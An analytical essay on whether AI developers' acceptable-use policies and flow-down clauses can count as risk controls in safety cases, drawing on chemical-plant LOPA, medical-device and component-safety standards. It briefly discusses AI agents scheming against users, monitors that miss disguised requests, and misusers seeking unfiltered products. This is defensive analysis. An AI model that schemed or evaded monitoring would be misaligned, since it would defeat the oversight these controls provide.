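# Acceptable-use policies and flow-down clauses as risk controls in AI safety cases

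## Safety cases, use restrictions and the route from developer to end user

An acceptable-use policy is a binding document that lists what users may not do with an AI developer's model, such as build weapons or break into computer systems. Many people use a model through another company's product, so developers can also put flow-down clauses in their contracts, which require companies that build on the model to impose the same restrictions on their own customers. These terms settle legal responsibility, and they can also appear in an argument about safety. A developer about to release a model may argue that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that monitoring software catches many of the rest, and that the terms forbid dangerous uses. Do the terms belong in that argument, and if so, how much risk do they remove?

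### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date its formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Other fields, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, breaks a safety case down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

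Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot does not give a beginner enough help to make a nerve agent, and cites a trial in which beginners with the chatbot planned the work no better than beginners with a search engine. The developer must also argue that the participants resembled the people it worries about, and that the tasks covered the steps where beginners usually fail, so the result should apply outside the trial. Feakins and colleagues find that this kind of reasoning is missing from one published framework, where the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence.

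*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). It sketches an example for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the annual probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. This argument does not rely on the developer's usage policy, which appears only in the description of the set-up, where an AI assistant watches activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff.

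An argument from incapacity gets harder to make as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* records that the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Once a developer concedes that a model could help cause a catastrophe, it has to argue from its risk controls, which are measures that lower the probability or severity of a harm. Use terms are one possible control. A control's credit is the amount of risk reduction that a safety argument claims for it. If the yearly probability of the catastrophe is *p* without the use terms, and the terms prevent a fraction *c* of it, then *p*(1 − *c*) remains. For illustration, if *p* is three in ten million, the terms would have to prevent more than two thirds of the risk to get below the sketch's objective of one in ten million. If they prevent a tenth, 2.7 in ten million remains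 and the case fails.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues also say that a safety case must be about outcomes rather than product features or process steps, and that its readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A developer therefore cannot rely only on the fact that its terms forbid weapons work. It must also explain why those terms would lead to fewer people attempting weapons work with the model, or fewer succeeding.

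A developer can also move the terms of use out of the safety case's argument and into its scope, claiming only that the model is safe when people use it as the policy allows. Restricting the scope is ordinary engineering practice, because risk depends on setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. A factory robot would probably endanger mainly the workers who repair it, so the control that matters most there may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they begin. An AI developer usually does not know the setting in which its model will be used, but a use policy can fix part of that setting by imposing conditions that the downstream firm must meet. This can be reasonable for accidents, but it makes the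 safety claim empty for deliberate misuse, because the people who pose that risk are the ones who will not follow the policy.

### Who writes safety cases for frontier AI

In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. The American rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) impose different requirements. *United States*, a November 2026 overview by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists California's duty on large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028. Federal proposals for audits and evaluations before release have not become law. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet California's act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose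 AI. In the framework, the company undertakes to document why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold, which is close in substance to a safety case. If the justification relied on use terms, discovering that a large customer ignores them would be one of those conditions.

So far developers write safety cases mainly for themselves. The AI Security Institute's researchers think the method is most useful at present for decisions inside the company, where one team writes the case, another looks for flaws in it, and a decision-maker accepts it or sends it back. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any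 frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines apply to training and leave out deployment, inside the company or outside it. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

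The institute's researchers concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, because nobody knows how to make the arguments robust. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, whereas engineers in other fields keep a case up to date from design until the system goes out of service. This objection is especially relevant to use terms, because developers can measure a refusal rate before release but can only see afterwards whether customers obey a policy. A case that relies on customers obeying a policy therefore has to be updated with new evidence for as long as the model stays in use.

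Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that frontier developers generally do not give customers a safety case for the model as a component, which customers could build into their own safety cases. They worked through the decision of an invented robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. For the risk that the agent schemes against its users, however, they could start from an argument that Google DeepMind had published.

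### Four kinds of term

Four legal instruments recur in the discussion of use restrictions, and they bind different people.

- An acceptable-use policy, which developers also call a usage policy, binds whoever agrees to it. A student who opens an account and ticks the box has promised, among other things, not to use the model to plan an attack on a power grid.
- A behavioural-use licence is a copyright licence for a model or its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) that permits use only if the user avoids listed behaviours. A university might download a model under a licence that allows research and commercial work but gives no permission for covert surveillance.
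- A flow-down clause is a contract term that obliges a party to impose the same duty on the next party down the chain. A developer sells access to a translation company, and the contract obliges the company to put the developer's weapons ban into its own customer terms.
- An audit right is a contractual right to inspect the other party's records, systems or premises. On thirty days' notice, say, the developer may examine the translation company's customer contracts and its log of misuse complaints. The developer may also hold this right for years and never exercise it.

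### Three routes to the end user

Buhl, Sett and colleagues treat who can access a model, and how, as a key part of the setting that a safety case must describe. The same terms can therefore support quite different arguments, depending on how the model gets from the upstream developer that trained it to the end user.

On the shortest route, the user has an account and a direct contract with the developer, and reaches the model through the developer's website or an API, which lets the user's software send requests to the developer's servers. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so it can see how the model is used, within any limits it has accepted on storing and reading customers' data. It can also suspend an account within minutes. The weak point is identity, because if anyone can open a free account, as in the sketch above, a suspended user can come back under another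 name.

Many users reach the model through an intermediary. This may be a cloud provider that offers the model on its own servers, or a deployer, a firm that sells a product built on the model. A sub-deployer builds on the deployer's product or resells it. The developer ordinarily has a contract only with its immediate customer, so the restrictions reach the end user only if every firm in between passes them on. What the developer can see depends on who runs the servers and on what the contracts allow. OpenAI reports that it monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", which leaves some settings unmonitored. Cutting off access also becomes less precise as more firms stand between the developer and the user, because the developer can stop serving a deployer but may be unable to cut off only one of the deployer's users.

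Developers have the least control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them without the developer's servers. A licence may bind the person who downloads the weights and require them to attach the same licence to any copy, but the developer cannot see how the copies are used. If it learns who a user is, it can declare the licence void and go to court, but the user's copy will still work. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers and disconnect them, so some control may remain, but the company may have no obligations to the developer beyond the licence.

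### An invented chain

When a model reaches users through intermediaries, the company that can see how it is used may not be the one that has a contract with the user or the power to intervene. In an imaginary example, Alder trains the model. Birch, a cloud reseller, runs it on its own servers and sells access. Cedar buys access from Birch for an app that helps laboratories write up experiments. Dogwood, a contract research laboratory, is one of Cedar's business clients and gives the app to its 200 employees.

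| Company | Has a contract with | Can see | Can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (developer) | Birch | What Birch reports or the contract entitles it to inspect | Birch, and so everyone below it |
| Birch (cloud reseller) | Alder, Cedar | Requests and answers, all under Cedar's account | Cedar, and so all of Cedar's clients |
| Cedar (app company) | Birch, Dogwood | Requests and answers, sorted by client | Dogwood |
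| Dogwood (business client) | Cedar, its employees | Which employee typed what, if it keeps records | The employee |

The parties closest to the end user know the most about who is making a request, and those further up the chain know less. Alder, at the top, may well have the strongest interest in preventing a catastrophe with the model, since its safety case is at stake.

Suppose one Dogwood employee asks the app, over several weeks, for help making a toxic agent easier to disperse. Alder's policy contains a term forbidding this, which anyone can check by reading the policy.

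The ban may also fail to reach the employee. Alder's contract requires Birch to pass the ban down, and Birch has put it into its contract with Cedar. But Cedar signed Dogwood on an older template that omits the ban, so Dogwood has promised nothing about toxic agents, and its employee has never heard of Alder. To show that the ban reaches the people concerned, Alder would need the signed contracts at each link, or at least a sound sample of them.

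Suppose Cedar repairs the template. The ban now binds Dogwood, but the employee carries on because nobody is checking. Birch could read the requests but sees them mixed with those of every other Cedar client; Cedar could sort them by client but has built no monitoring. Separate evidence is needed that the firms would detect breaches, and a count of past detections is not enough because it omits the breaches that nobody caught. A better test would be to plant known breaches in the traffic and measure what share the firms find and how quickly. Firms can also learn of breaches by means other than monitoring. OpenAI's governance framework lists reports from staff and users, notices from regulators or the press, and review of activity off the platform among the ways the company may learn of an incident.

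Finally, Cedar may notice the requests and do nothing beyond emailing Dogwood. A breach has consequences only if someone with the power to act does so. Dogwood could discipline the employee, Cedar could close the account, or Birch could threaten to disconnect Cedar unless it closes the account. The relevant evidence is a record of what firms did after confirmed breaches and how long they took. Timing matters because closing the account after the employee has the answers is too late to prevent this misuse, though it may deter others or prevent a second attempt.

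The four conditions are related, but failing one does not always mean failing the others. Some people will obey a rule that nobody monitors, because it is a rule or because they think someone might be watching. Birch can also block repeated dangerous requests from a person who never agreed to any terms. In that case the block reduced the risk, and a safety case that also credits the ban in Alder's policy with preventing the same harm counts the reduction twice.

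## When process safety gives credit to a written rule

Chemical plants present the same problem. A plant's owner may rely on a relief valve, an alarm and a written instruction to prevent one explosion, and engineers have to decide how much each reduces the risk. Over about thirty years they have developed rules for when an instruction can be credited with reducing risk, and an instruction on its own does not meet them.

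### Why procedures rank low

Safety professionals rank controls using the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, lists five levels from most to least preferred: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. For example, a factory using a solvent that gives off toxic fumes could stop using it, switch to a milder one, install an extraction hood, limit how long each person works with it, or hand out masks.

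According to a training sheet also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, the two middle levels differ in that engineering controls require a physical change to the workplace, while administrative controls require a worker or employer to do something. The extraction hood works even when everyone is tired and behind schedule, but the time limit works only if somebody keeps track of the time. An acceptable-use policy is an administrative control because it has no effect unless people follow it or somebody makes them.

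The hierarchy is a guide to which controls to try first, and it doesn't quantify how effective any of them is. An older version of the NIOSH page describes the higher levels only as "potentially more effective and protective". A procedure that people practise every month could well be more reliable than an unmaintained machine.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) does use numbers. An analyst follows one possible accident from its cause to its consequence and works out the probability that every safeguard along the way fails. Several chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think engineers have probably performed several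 million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the textbook.

1. The analyst estimates the initiating event frequency, which is how often something happens that would lead to the accident if nothing stopped it.
2. The analyst lists the independent protection layers. Each of these can stop the sequence by itself, whatever caused it and whether or not the other safeguards work.
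3. Each layer gets a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed.
4. The analyst multiplies the frequency by all of these probabilities and compares the result with the frequency that the company is prepared to tolerate.

The accident frequency is *f* = *F* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …, where *F* is the initiating event frequency and each *P* is one layer's probability of failure on demand.

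An imaginary fuel tank has a level gauge that sticks about once in ten years, so *F* is 0.1 a year. A written procedure tells an operator to measure the level by hand every hour and stop the pump if the tank is nearly full. The analyst assumes that the procedure fails one time in ten. A separate automatic switch that shuts the inlet valve fails one time in a hundred. The overflow frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one overflow in 10,000 years. If that is the highest frequency the company will tolerate, the tank passes.

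If the analyst gives the procedure no credit, the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is ten times higher, and the tank fails the assessment. The company would then have to add another layer or make the switch ten times more reliable. The tank is the same in both calculations, so the verdict depends entirely on whether the procedure deserves credit for a factor of 0.1.

The earlier formula for AI used *c* for the fraction of risk that a control prevents, which is one minus the probability of failure on demand. If that probability is 0.1, the control stops nine in ten of the accidents that reach it. That is a high success rate for a written rule, but analysts are tempted to claim it. Bridges and colleagues report that when a result comes out too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding factors that may not apply to the accident in question.

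### Four tests for a protection layer

Course slides from Purdue University give four tests that a safeguard must pass before an analyst may count it.

- It must be specific, meaning that somebody designed it to prevent this particular hazard.
- It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer. If the operator in the example reads the stuck gauge instead of measuring by hand, the procedure fails exactly when the tank needs it, and its probability of failure is 1.
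- It must be dependable, which means that it reduces the risk at least tenfold.
- It must be auditable, so that people can check from tests and records that it works.

According to the slides, analysts should also not count training or preventive maintenance as a layer, or credit the operator more than once. This is partly because a protection layer acts after the initiating event, whereas training mostly makes mistakes rarer. The benefit of training belongs in the initiating event frequency, or in the failure probability of the response that people trained for, so also giving training its own factor of 0.1 counts the benefit twice.

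Signs have a similar problem. Many plants have a relief valve that opens if the pressure is too high, with a manual valve beside it that workers close during maintenance. The manual valve must be open at all other times, so workers seal it open and attach a tag. When several companies checked, they found the manual valve closed, with the "sealed open" tag still in place, about 1% to 4% of the time. Bridges and colleagues compare this with the relief valve's own failure probability of 0.1% to 2%, which means the rule about the manual valve was often the least reliable part of the safeguard.

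In response, the Center for Chemical Process Safety's later guidelines set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1. A plant may claim a lower probability if an independent audit shows that workers leave the valve closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs hardware, such as a system of keys, that prevents start-up until the path is open.

### When an operator's response earns credit

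The best-known human protection layer is an operator who responds to an alarm. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) sets out what a plant needs before it may count this response as a protection layer. An alarm or reading must indicate the problem, and a written guide must explain how to respond. The operator must be physically able to carry out the response. This needs checking because some valves take several people more than an hour to close. Operators must practise the response, typically about once a year, and the plant must keep records of how they did.

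The operator must also have time to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and finish doing it before the accident becomes unavoidable. If at least 20 minutes are available, the usual failure probability is 0.1, though some companies accept 10 or even 5 minutes when the whole response happens inside a control room. LOPA does not normally allow a lower figure, but human reliability specialists sometimes use 0.01 when more than 40 minutes are available and they have done a much more detailed study.

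Bridges and Clark say that some companies wrongly claim the 0.1 just because they have a procedure and a training programme. In their scheme, analysts assume the response is certain to fail if the written guide omits it, initial training does not emphasise it, or operators do not practise it often enough. A written procedure is therefore necessary for the credit but not sufficient.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, leads to almost the same limit. Chambers (2016), an engineer at the laboratory of the British safety regulator HSE, explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* that when a plant's ordinary control system serves as a protection layer, the standard gives it credit for reducing risk by a factor of less than ten. British guidance treats the operator's actions as part of that control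 system. The standard gives little or no help with including human behaviour in the analysis.

Chambers also says that HSE refuses credit if the operator depends on the control system's own sensor and alarm, if the response uses a valve that another layer already uses, or if the operator has other demands on their time. Companies often justify the claim that the operator would notice the hazard but don't address whether the operator would then do the right thing.

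People who work together are rarely independent of each other. Bridges and Clark assume that if one member of a work group causes the initiating event, nobody else in that group, including the supervisor, can serve as a safeguard. A separate group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has an incentive to find and report mistakes, and has records showing that it does so. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after a fuel-depot fire, says the simplest approach is to give no credit for people correcting their own errors. It allows exceptions if a specialist analyses them in detail. It also notes that checks between colleagues often reduce risk less than people expect, partly because operators may be reluctant to check each other.

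### How often people skip a step

Many of the error rates behind these rules come from a handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants, whose main author was Alan Swain. Bridges and Clark reproduce its estimates of how often a person leaves out one item of a written procedure.

| How the person uses the procedure | Chance of omitting an item |
|---|---|
| Ticks off a list of up to 10 items | 0.001 |
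| Ticks off a longer list | 0.003 |
| Follows a list of up to 10 items without ticking them off | 0.003 |
| Follows a longer list without ticking it off | 0.01 |
| Has a written procedure but does not use it | 0.05 |

Someone who ignores the procedure is fifty times as likely to omit an item as someone who works through a short checklist properly. The figures also assume good conditions, including rested staff, clear instructions and regular practice. Bridges and Clark estimate that fatigue can multiply errors by up to 20 and a badly designed control panel by 10 or more. They doubt that many chemical plants meet most of these conditions.

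One company gave Bridges and Clark six years of records on four start-up procedures of 46 to 71 steps each. Its staff had used the procedures 17 times and made seven recorded errors, four of which could have started an accident. The error rate was only 0.7% per step, but that amounts to two errors for every five start-ups. For the start-up before the accident at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, Bridges and Clark put the error rate at about 0.2, or one step in five. They do not show how they reached this figure, and a start-up that ended in disaster is likely to have had more errors than most. Still, their estimate is twenty times the 0.01 per step commonly assumed in LOPA.

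Drills give more favourable results. Three chemical companies, in Texas, Canada and Malaysia, handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. Nobody failed in 98 tests of 12 responses, and average times were 2 to 7 minutes, well within the limits of 10 to 30 minutes. If the 98 tests are comparable, the true failure rate is probably below about 3%. Bridges and Clark suggest doubling observed error rates to allow for the stress of a real emergency, which would still give a rate under 10%. But the card told operators about the alarm, so the tests did not measure how often people miss one. Some responses were also tested only five times, and five successes in a row are quite possible even if the operator fails one time in three.

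British fuel depots show what regulators may do when they stop trusting this kind of safeguard. Chambers explains that before December 2005, depots relied on operators both to control tank filling and to catch anything that went wrong. That month, workers at the Buncefield depot overfilled a petrol tank, and the resulting explosions and fire engulfed 20 large tanks and cost around £1 billion. Afterwards, depots kept the operators' tasks and added an electromechanical device as the last layer of protection.

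Even careful estimates become unreliable when analysts multiply several of them. Bridges and colleagues think a typical factor could be ten times too high or too low. The errors may not cancel out, because the same managers are responsible for maintaining all the safeguards. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, where licensing analyses put the risk of a meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 years of reactor operation. Three of these are unpublished, so outsiders cannot check them, but the other five alone give a rate more than 500 times the predicted one.

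They conclude that a calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year is not supportable. The target in the safety-case sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues is one in ten million, a thousand times lower. It is hard to see how a developer could show a risk that low by multiplying estimates for refusals, monitoring and terms of use.

### Whether a warning reduces risk

MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* lists three kinds of risk control under ISO 14971, the international standard on the subject. In the standard's order of preference, they are changes to the design, protective measures, and safety information. A manufacturer worried that an infusion pump might deliver too much of a drug should first try to build a pump that cannot do so, then add an alarm, and only then write a warning in the manual.

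The European edition of 2012 went further and, according to the certification company LRQA, did not let manufacturers claim any additional risk reduction from information they gave to users. If the only new control was a label, the risk score had to stay the same. Manufacturers also had to apply every kind of control, even if the first had made the risk acceptable, unless the others would add nothing to safety.

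ISO takes the opposite view. Its guide to the standard treats information for safety as a form of risk control, and separates it from telling users what risk remains. For example, "Do not use this pump near an MRI scanner" tells the user how to avoid a harm, whereas "this pump may cause bruising" only tells them that the harm is possible. The 2019 revision of the standard removed an annex that had caused much of the disagreement, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. *Risk Management for MDR*, from the consultancy NAMSA, notes that the European regulation on medical devices takes precedence wherever it differs from the standard, so the dispute is now partly a legal one.

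Warnings sometimes work, since some nurses will read the line about the scanner and move the pump. The case for the strict rule is that a manufacturer cannot tell from the wording how many will, and that a label is much cheaper than a new design. If labels earned credit automatically, manufacturers would have a reason to write more of them and redesign less. An AI developer has the same incentive, because adding a line to a use policy costs almost nothing.

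### A use policy under the four tests

British inspectors expect a protection layer to detect a problem, decide what to do and then do it. A policy that forbids work on chemical weapons but that nobody monitors does none of these, even though its wording is specific because it names the hazard.

The policy also fails the test of independence, at least for deliberate misuse. The accident sequence begins when a user decides to break the rule, and the safeguard depends on that same user obeying it. The British guidance gives operators no credit for catching their own errors, and the case for credit is even weaker here because the user breaks the rule on purpose. To show that the policy is dependable, the developer would need evidence that it stops nine in ten attempts at misuse. Without monitoring, nobody can audit the policy either, because there are no records of whether users obey it.

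A bare policy may still prevent some harm. A clinic might plan to let a chatbot set drug doses, read that the developer forbids this, and drop the idea. The policy may also deter some people with worse intentions. In LOPA these effects belong in the initiating event frequency, like the effects of training. If 100 people a year would try something dangerous and the policy discourages 20 of them, the developer should start its calculation from 80. But if the developer estimated the number of attempts from its own records, collected while the policy was in force, the estimate already includes the policy's effect and the developer must not subtract it again.

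If the developer adds software that flags suspicious requests, staff who review them, and the power to close accounts, the arrangement is much closer to an operator answering an alarm and could earn credit for the same reasons. A signal starts the response, somebody other than the misuser carries it out, and the developer can rehearse it and count the failures. The policy's role is like that of the operator's written guide. It defines for the reviewer what counts as a violation and gives the company a contractual right to act.

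Everything in this arrangement forms a single layer, and its failure probability has to cover every part. Suppose the software flags 95% of dangerous requests, reviewers judge 90% of the flagged ones correctly, and they close the account in time in 80% of those cases. The layer then works 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 68% of the time, so its probability of failure on demand is 0.32, which is too high to count in LOPA. Each part would have to succeed about 97% of the time to bring that probability down to 0.1. Closing the account in time may be the hardest part, because a user can get a dangerous answer in seconds, and an operator with less than five minutes to respond would usually get no credit.

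The developer could measure these numbers with planted breaches, like those proposed for Alder's chain, and choose the sample size as process safety does. For a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarms, Bridges and Clark propose testing a random sample of 131 of the 2,600 operator-alarm combinations each year and withdrawing the credit from all 2,600 if eight or more fail. They would halve the permitted number of failures to allow for stress. For an AI developer, the result would be informative only if the planted requests resembled real ones. Unlike a stuck gauge, a determined misuser can also look for the product with the weakest monitoring.

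Some engineers would call this too strict. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that LOPA's usual approach is pessimistic when it ignores a safeguard that is only partly dependent on another, although treating that safeguard as fully independent may be too optimistic. The objection has some merit for AI, because a safety case need not round to factors of ten, and monitoring that stops 68% of dangerous requests is worth having.

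But the chance that refusal and monitoring both fail is the chance that refusal fails multiplied by the chance that monitoring fails in those same cases. A user who disguises a request well enough to get past the refusal may well get it past the monitor too. If monitoring misses 32% of all dangerous requests but 80% of those that the model answers, it removes only a fifth of the remaining risk. A developer that tests its monitoring with crude requests, which the model would have refused anyway, will not discover this.

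## Safety arguments that rely on conditions a deployer must meet

Unlike the owner of a chemical plant, an AI developer that sells through other firms may be unable to choose the safeguards or check whether they are used, because they may be part of another company's product. Companies that make sensors, car parts and railway signals have long had this difficulty, since they must say how safe a part is before they know what the buyer will build with it. They handle it by stating assumptions of use, which are conditions that the downstream party must meet for the supplier's safety claim to hold.

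### Conditions that come with a component

Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, a supplier that claims a part complies must write a safety manual for it. The manual sets out how the part can fail and how often, the limits on its use, and the tests and maintenance it needs.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a Safety Element out of Context, which is a part designed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker later compares these assumptions with the real design. If an assumption is false, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

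EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, has the most explicit rule about passing conditions on. A supplier's safety case lists the product's safety-related application conditions. A company that builds the product into a larger system must show in its own safety case that it has met each condition, or add the condition to its list for the next party.

The table gives an invented condition for each standard and a typical division of the work.

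| Condition | Who accepts it | Who carries it out | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508: test this pressure sensor every year | The engineer who designs the shutdown system | The plant's maintenance staff | The plant's owner, from test records |
| ISO 26262: ignore this steering sensor if its readings jump | The carmaker | The carmaker's software team | The carmaker, by testing the sensor in the vehicle |
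| EN 50129: check that the track is empty before resetting this axle counter | The signalling company, which passes it to the railway | The railway's signallers | The railway checks the practice, and an independent assessor checks the safety case |

An axle counter detects trains by counting the wheels that enter and leave a stretch of track. After a power cut the count is unreliable, and the signalling company's equipment has no other way to detect a train, so only the railway can make sure the track is clear before the counter is reset. If the signalling company leaves this condition out of the handover documents, its safety case still looks complete, but signallers will reset the counter without checking the track.

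The railway rule requires the receiving company to account for each condition in a document that an assessor reads. A flow-down clause is similar but lacks this important requirement. It makes a deployer repeat a restriction in its own contracts, and the deployer may have no safety case in which to account for it.

Even with good paperwork, the supplier has to guess what buyers will do. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on the project, describe a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might put one motor on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. The supplier had to analyse every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

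### Component safety cases for AI models

McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case for AI in four modules. The modules might apply, for example, to a hospital that uses an AI system to decide which patients to see first.

- The general-purpose model argument comes from the developer and covers the model's dangerous capabilities and its guardrails, with evidence from evaluations and attempts to break them.
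- The purpose-specific model argument covers the version adapted for sorting patients, including any documents that the system looks up before it answers.
- The system safety argument covers the hospital's procedures, such as whether a nurse can overrule the ranking.
- The ethics argument covers the trade-off between benefits and risks, and whether the people affected or their representatives accept it.

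Assumptions of use would connect these modules. The developer might claim that the guardrails work as long as the hospital's supplier does not retrain the model, and the supplier would have to show that it had not done so. McDermid and colleagues also want developers to tell customers how their models tend to go wrong, in a form they can use. For example, a developer may know that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. A carmaker has to turn this into a question about whether German road signs would confuse a system trained on French ones. Doing this reliably is still a research problem.

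Feakins and colleagues object to dividing AI safety cases into components, such as a separate case for the first stage of training, because the strength of a safety case is that it assesses the whole system. Ibrahim Habli is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible because the modular case keeps an argument about the whole system above the argument about the model. The objection applies when nobody writes that system-level argument, and a small firm that puts a chatbot on its website is unlikely to write one.

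In the robotics trial by Barrett and colleagues, an invented company called RobotCorp tried to use a developer's safety case as a component of its own. Google DeepMind had argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming in any deployment inside Google. RobotCorp could not rely on this, partly because the argument assumed Google's own arrangements for overseeing the model, which customers do not get. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The argument also had known, unresolved weaknesses.

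The oversight inside Google was in effect an unwritten assumption of use. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to write such assumptions down as "safety application conditions" and to state the obligations these place on the customer. They also want developers to describe how the model can fail and be attacked, and to publish capability evaluations for an identified version of the model. The version matters because an update can make a condition inadequate. RobotCorp's draft safety case covers only three months, and a new version of the model is not allowed to add code to the company's products until the company has validated it.

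Suppliers in every other safety-critical market reportedly provide justifications for their components. Without these, customers of frontier AI developers have to design their own controls and prove that they work, which was difficult in the trial. RobotCorp's team went from deciding whether to deploy the coding agent to deciding whether to keep investing in controls and evidence.

The draft case also includes a small restriction on how RobotCorp's safety and cybersecurity teams may use the agent. Barrett and colleagues list the possibility of undetected violations as an open problem and suggest that monitoring might solve it. RobotCorp is a single company with authority over its own staff, whereas a developer that sets the same kind of condition for a customer's customer is much less likely to find out whether anyone follows it.

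### How much protection reaches the end of the chain

In a hypothetical supply chain, Alder develops a model, Birch resells access to it, Cedar builds an app on it, and Dogwood uses the app. Alder's safety case relies on every product built on the model running a filter for requests about toxic agents. This holds only if Birch supplies the filter and requires it in Cedar's contract, Cedar builds it into the app, and Dogwood leaves it switched on.

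In an illustrative case, each of the three firms does its part with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests wherever it is running. The coverage, which is the probability that the filter is running at the end of the chain, is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. The arrangement therefore stops 0.73 × 0.95 = 69% of dangerous requests, and about 31% of the risk remains.

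The condition therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about three. Assuming full coverage in the safety case would give a factor of twenty, and process engineers would want at least ten to count the arrangement as a protection layer. In general, if *n* firms in the chain each do their part with probability *q* and the safeguard has effectiveness *e*, the remaining share of the risk is 1 − *e* × *q*ⁿ. With *q* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.95, this share depends heavily on the number of firms.

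| Firms that must act | Coverage | Risk remaining | Risk reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 23.1% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 30.7% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 43.9% | 2.3 |

Improving the filter does not help much. Even a perfect filter would leave 27% of the risk, because it does nothing where nobody runs it. With the original filter, raising each firm's reliability from 90% to 95% would leave 19%, and reducing the risk tenfold would require each firm to do its part about 98% of the time. Birch could also shorten the chain by running the filter on its own servers. Cedar and Dogwood could not then leave it out, so only Birch would have to act.

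Alder cannot get the 0.9 figure from its contracts, because a firm can sign a condition and ignore it. One possible source of realistic figures is defence contracting, where buyers have checked whether some subcontractors comply with the cybersecurity clauses they accepted.

### Misusers who look for the gap

The 31% figure is based on the assumption that dangerous requests are no more common in products without the filter than in products with it. The assumption may be roughly right for accidents, because a clinic choosing a note-writing app has no reason to prefer one without a filter for toxic agents.

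Someone who wants to make a toxic agent has a reason to look for an unfiltered product. If 73% of products run the filter and a misuser tries five at random, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79%. Suppose half of all misusers keep looking until they find an unfiltered product, and the rest use the first product they find. The remaining risk is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 65%, so the condition reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.5. If every misuser finds an unfiltered product, the condition doesn't reduce the risk at all.

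A high rate of compliance among deployers can be misleading. If 99 deployers in 100 run a required filter and misusers all know about the hundredth, the filter covers 99% of deployers but almost none of the misusers. Noncompliance matters less if the unfiltered product is hard to find or access, for example because it serves only one hospital's staff. A developer that wants to rely on this condition in its safety case needs to know which deployers ignore it and who can reach their products.

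Failures with a shared cause can also make the estimate too optimistic. A firm with careless managers may drop Alder's condition and fail to check who its customers are. If unguarded products receive 40% of dangerous requests instead of 27%, the remaining risk is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 43%.

Within a single chain, though, shared causes of failure can raise coverage. All three firms have to act for the filter to run, so coverage is highest when their failures coincide. If the firms only ever failed together, because of one shared misunderstanding, coverage would be 0.9 instead of 0.73.

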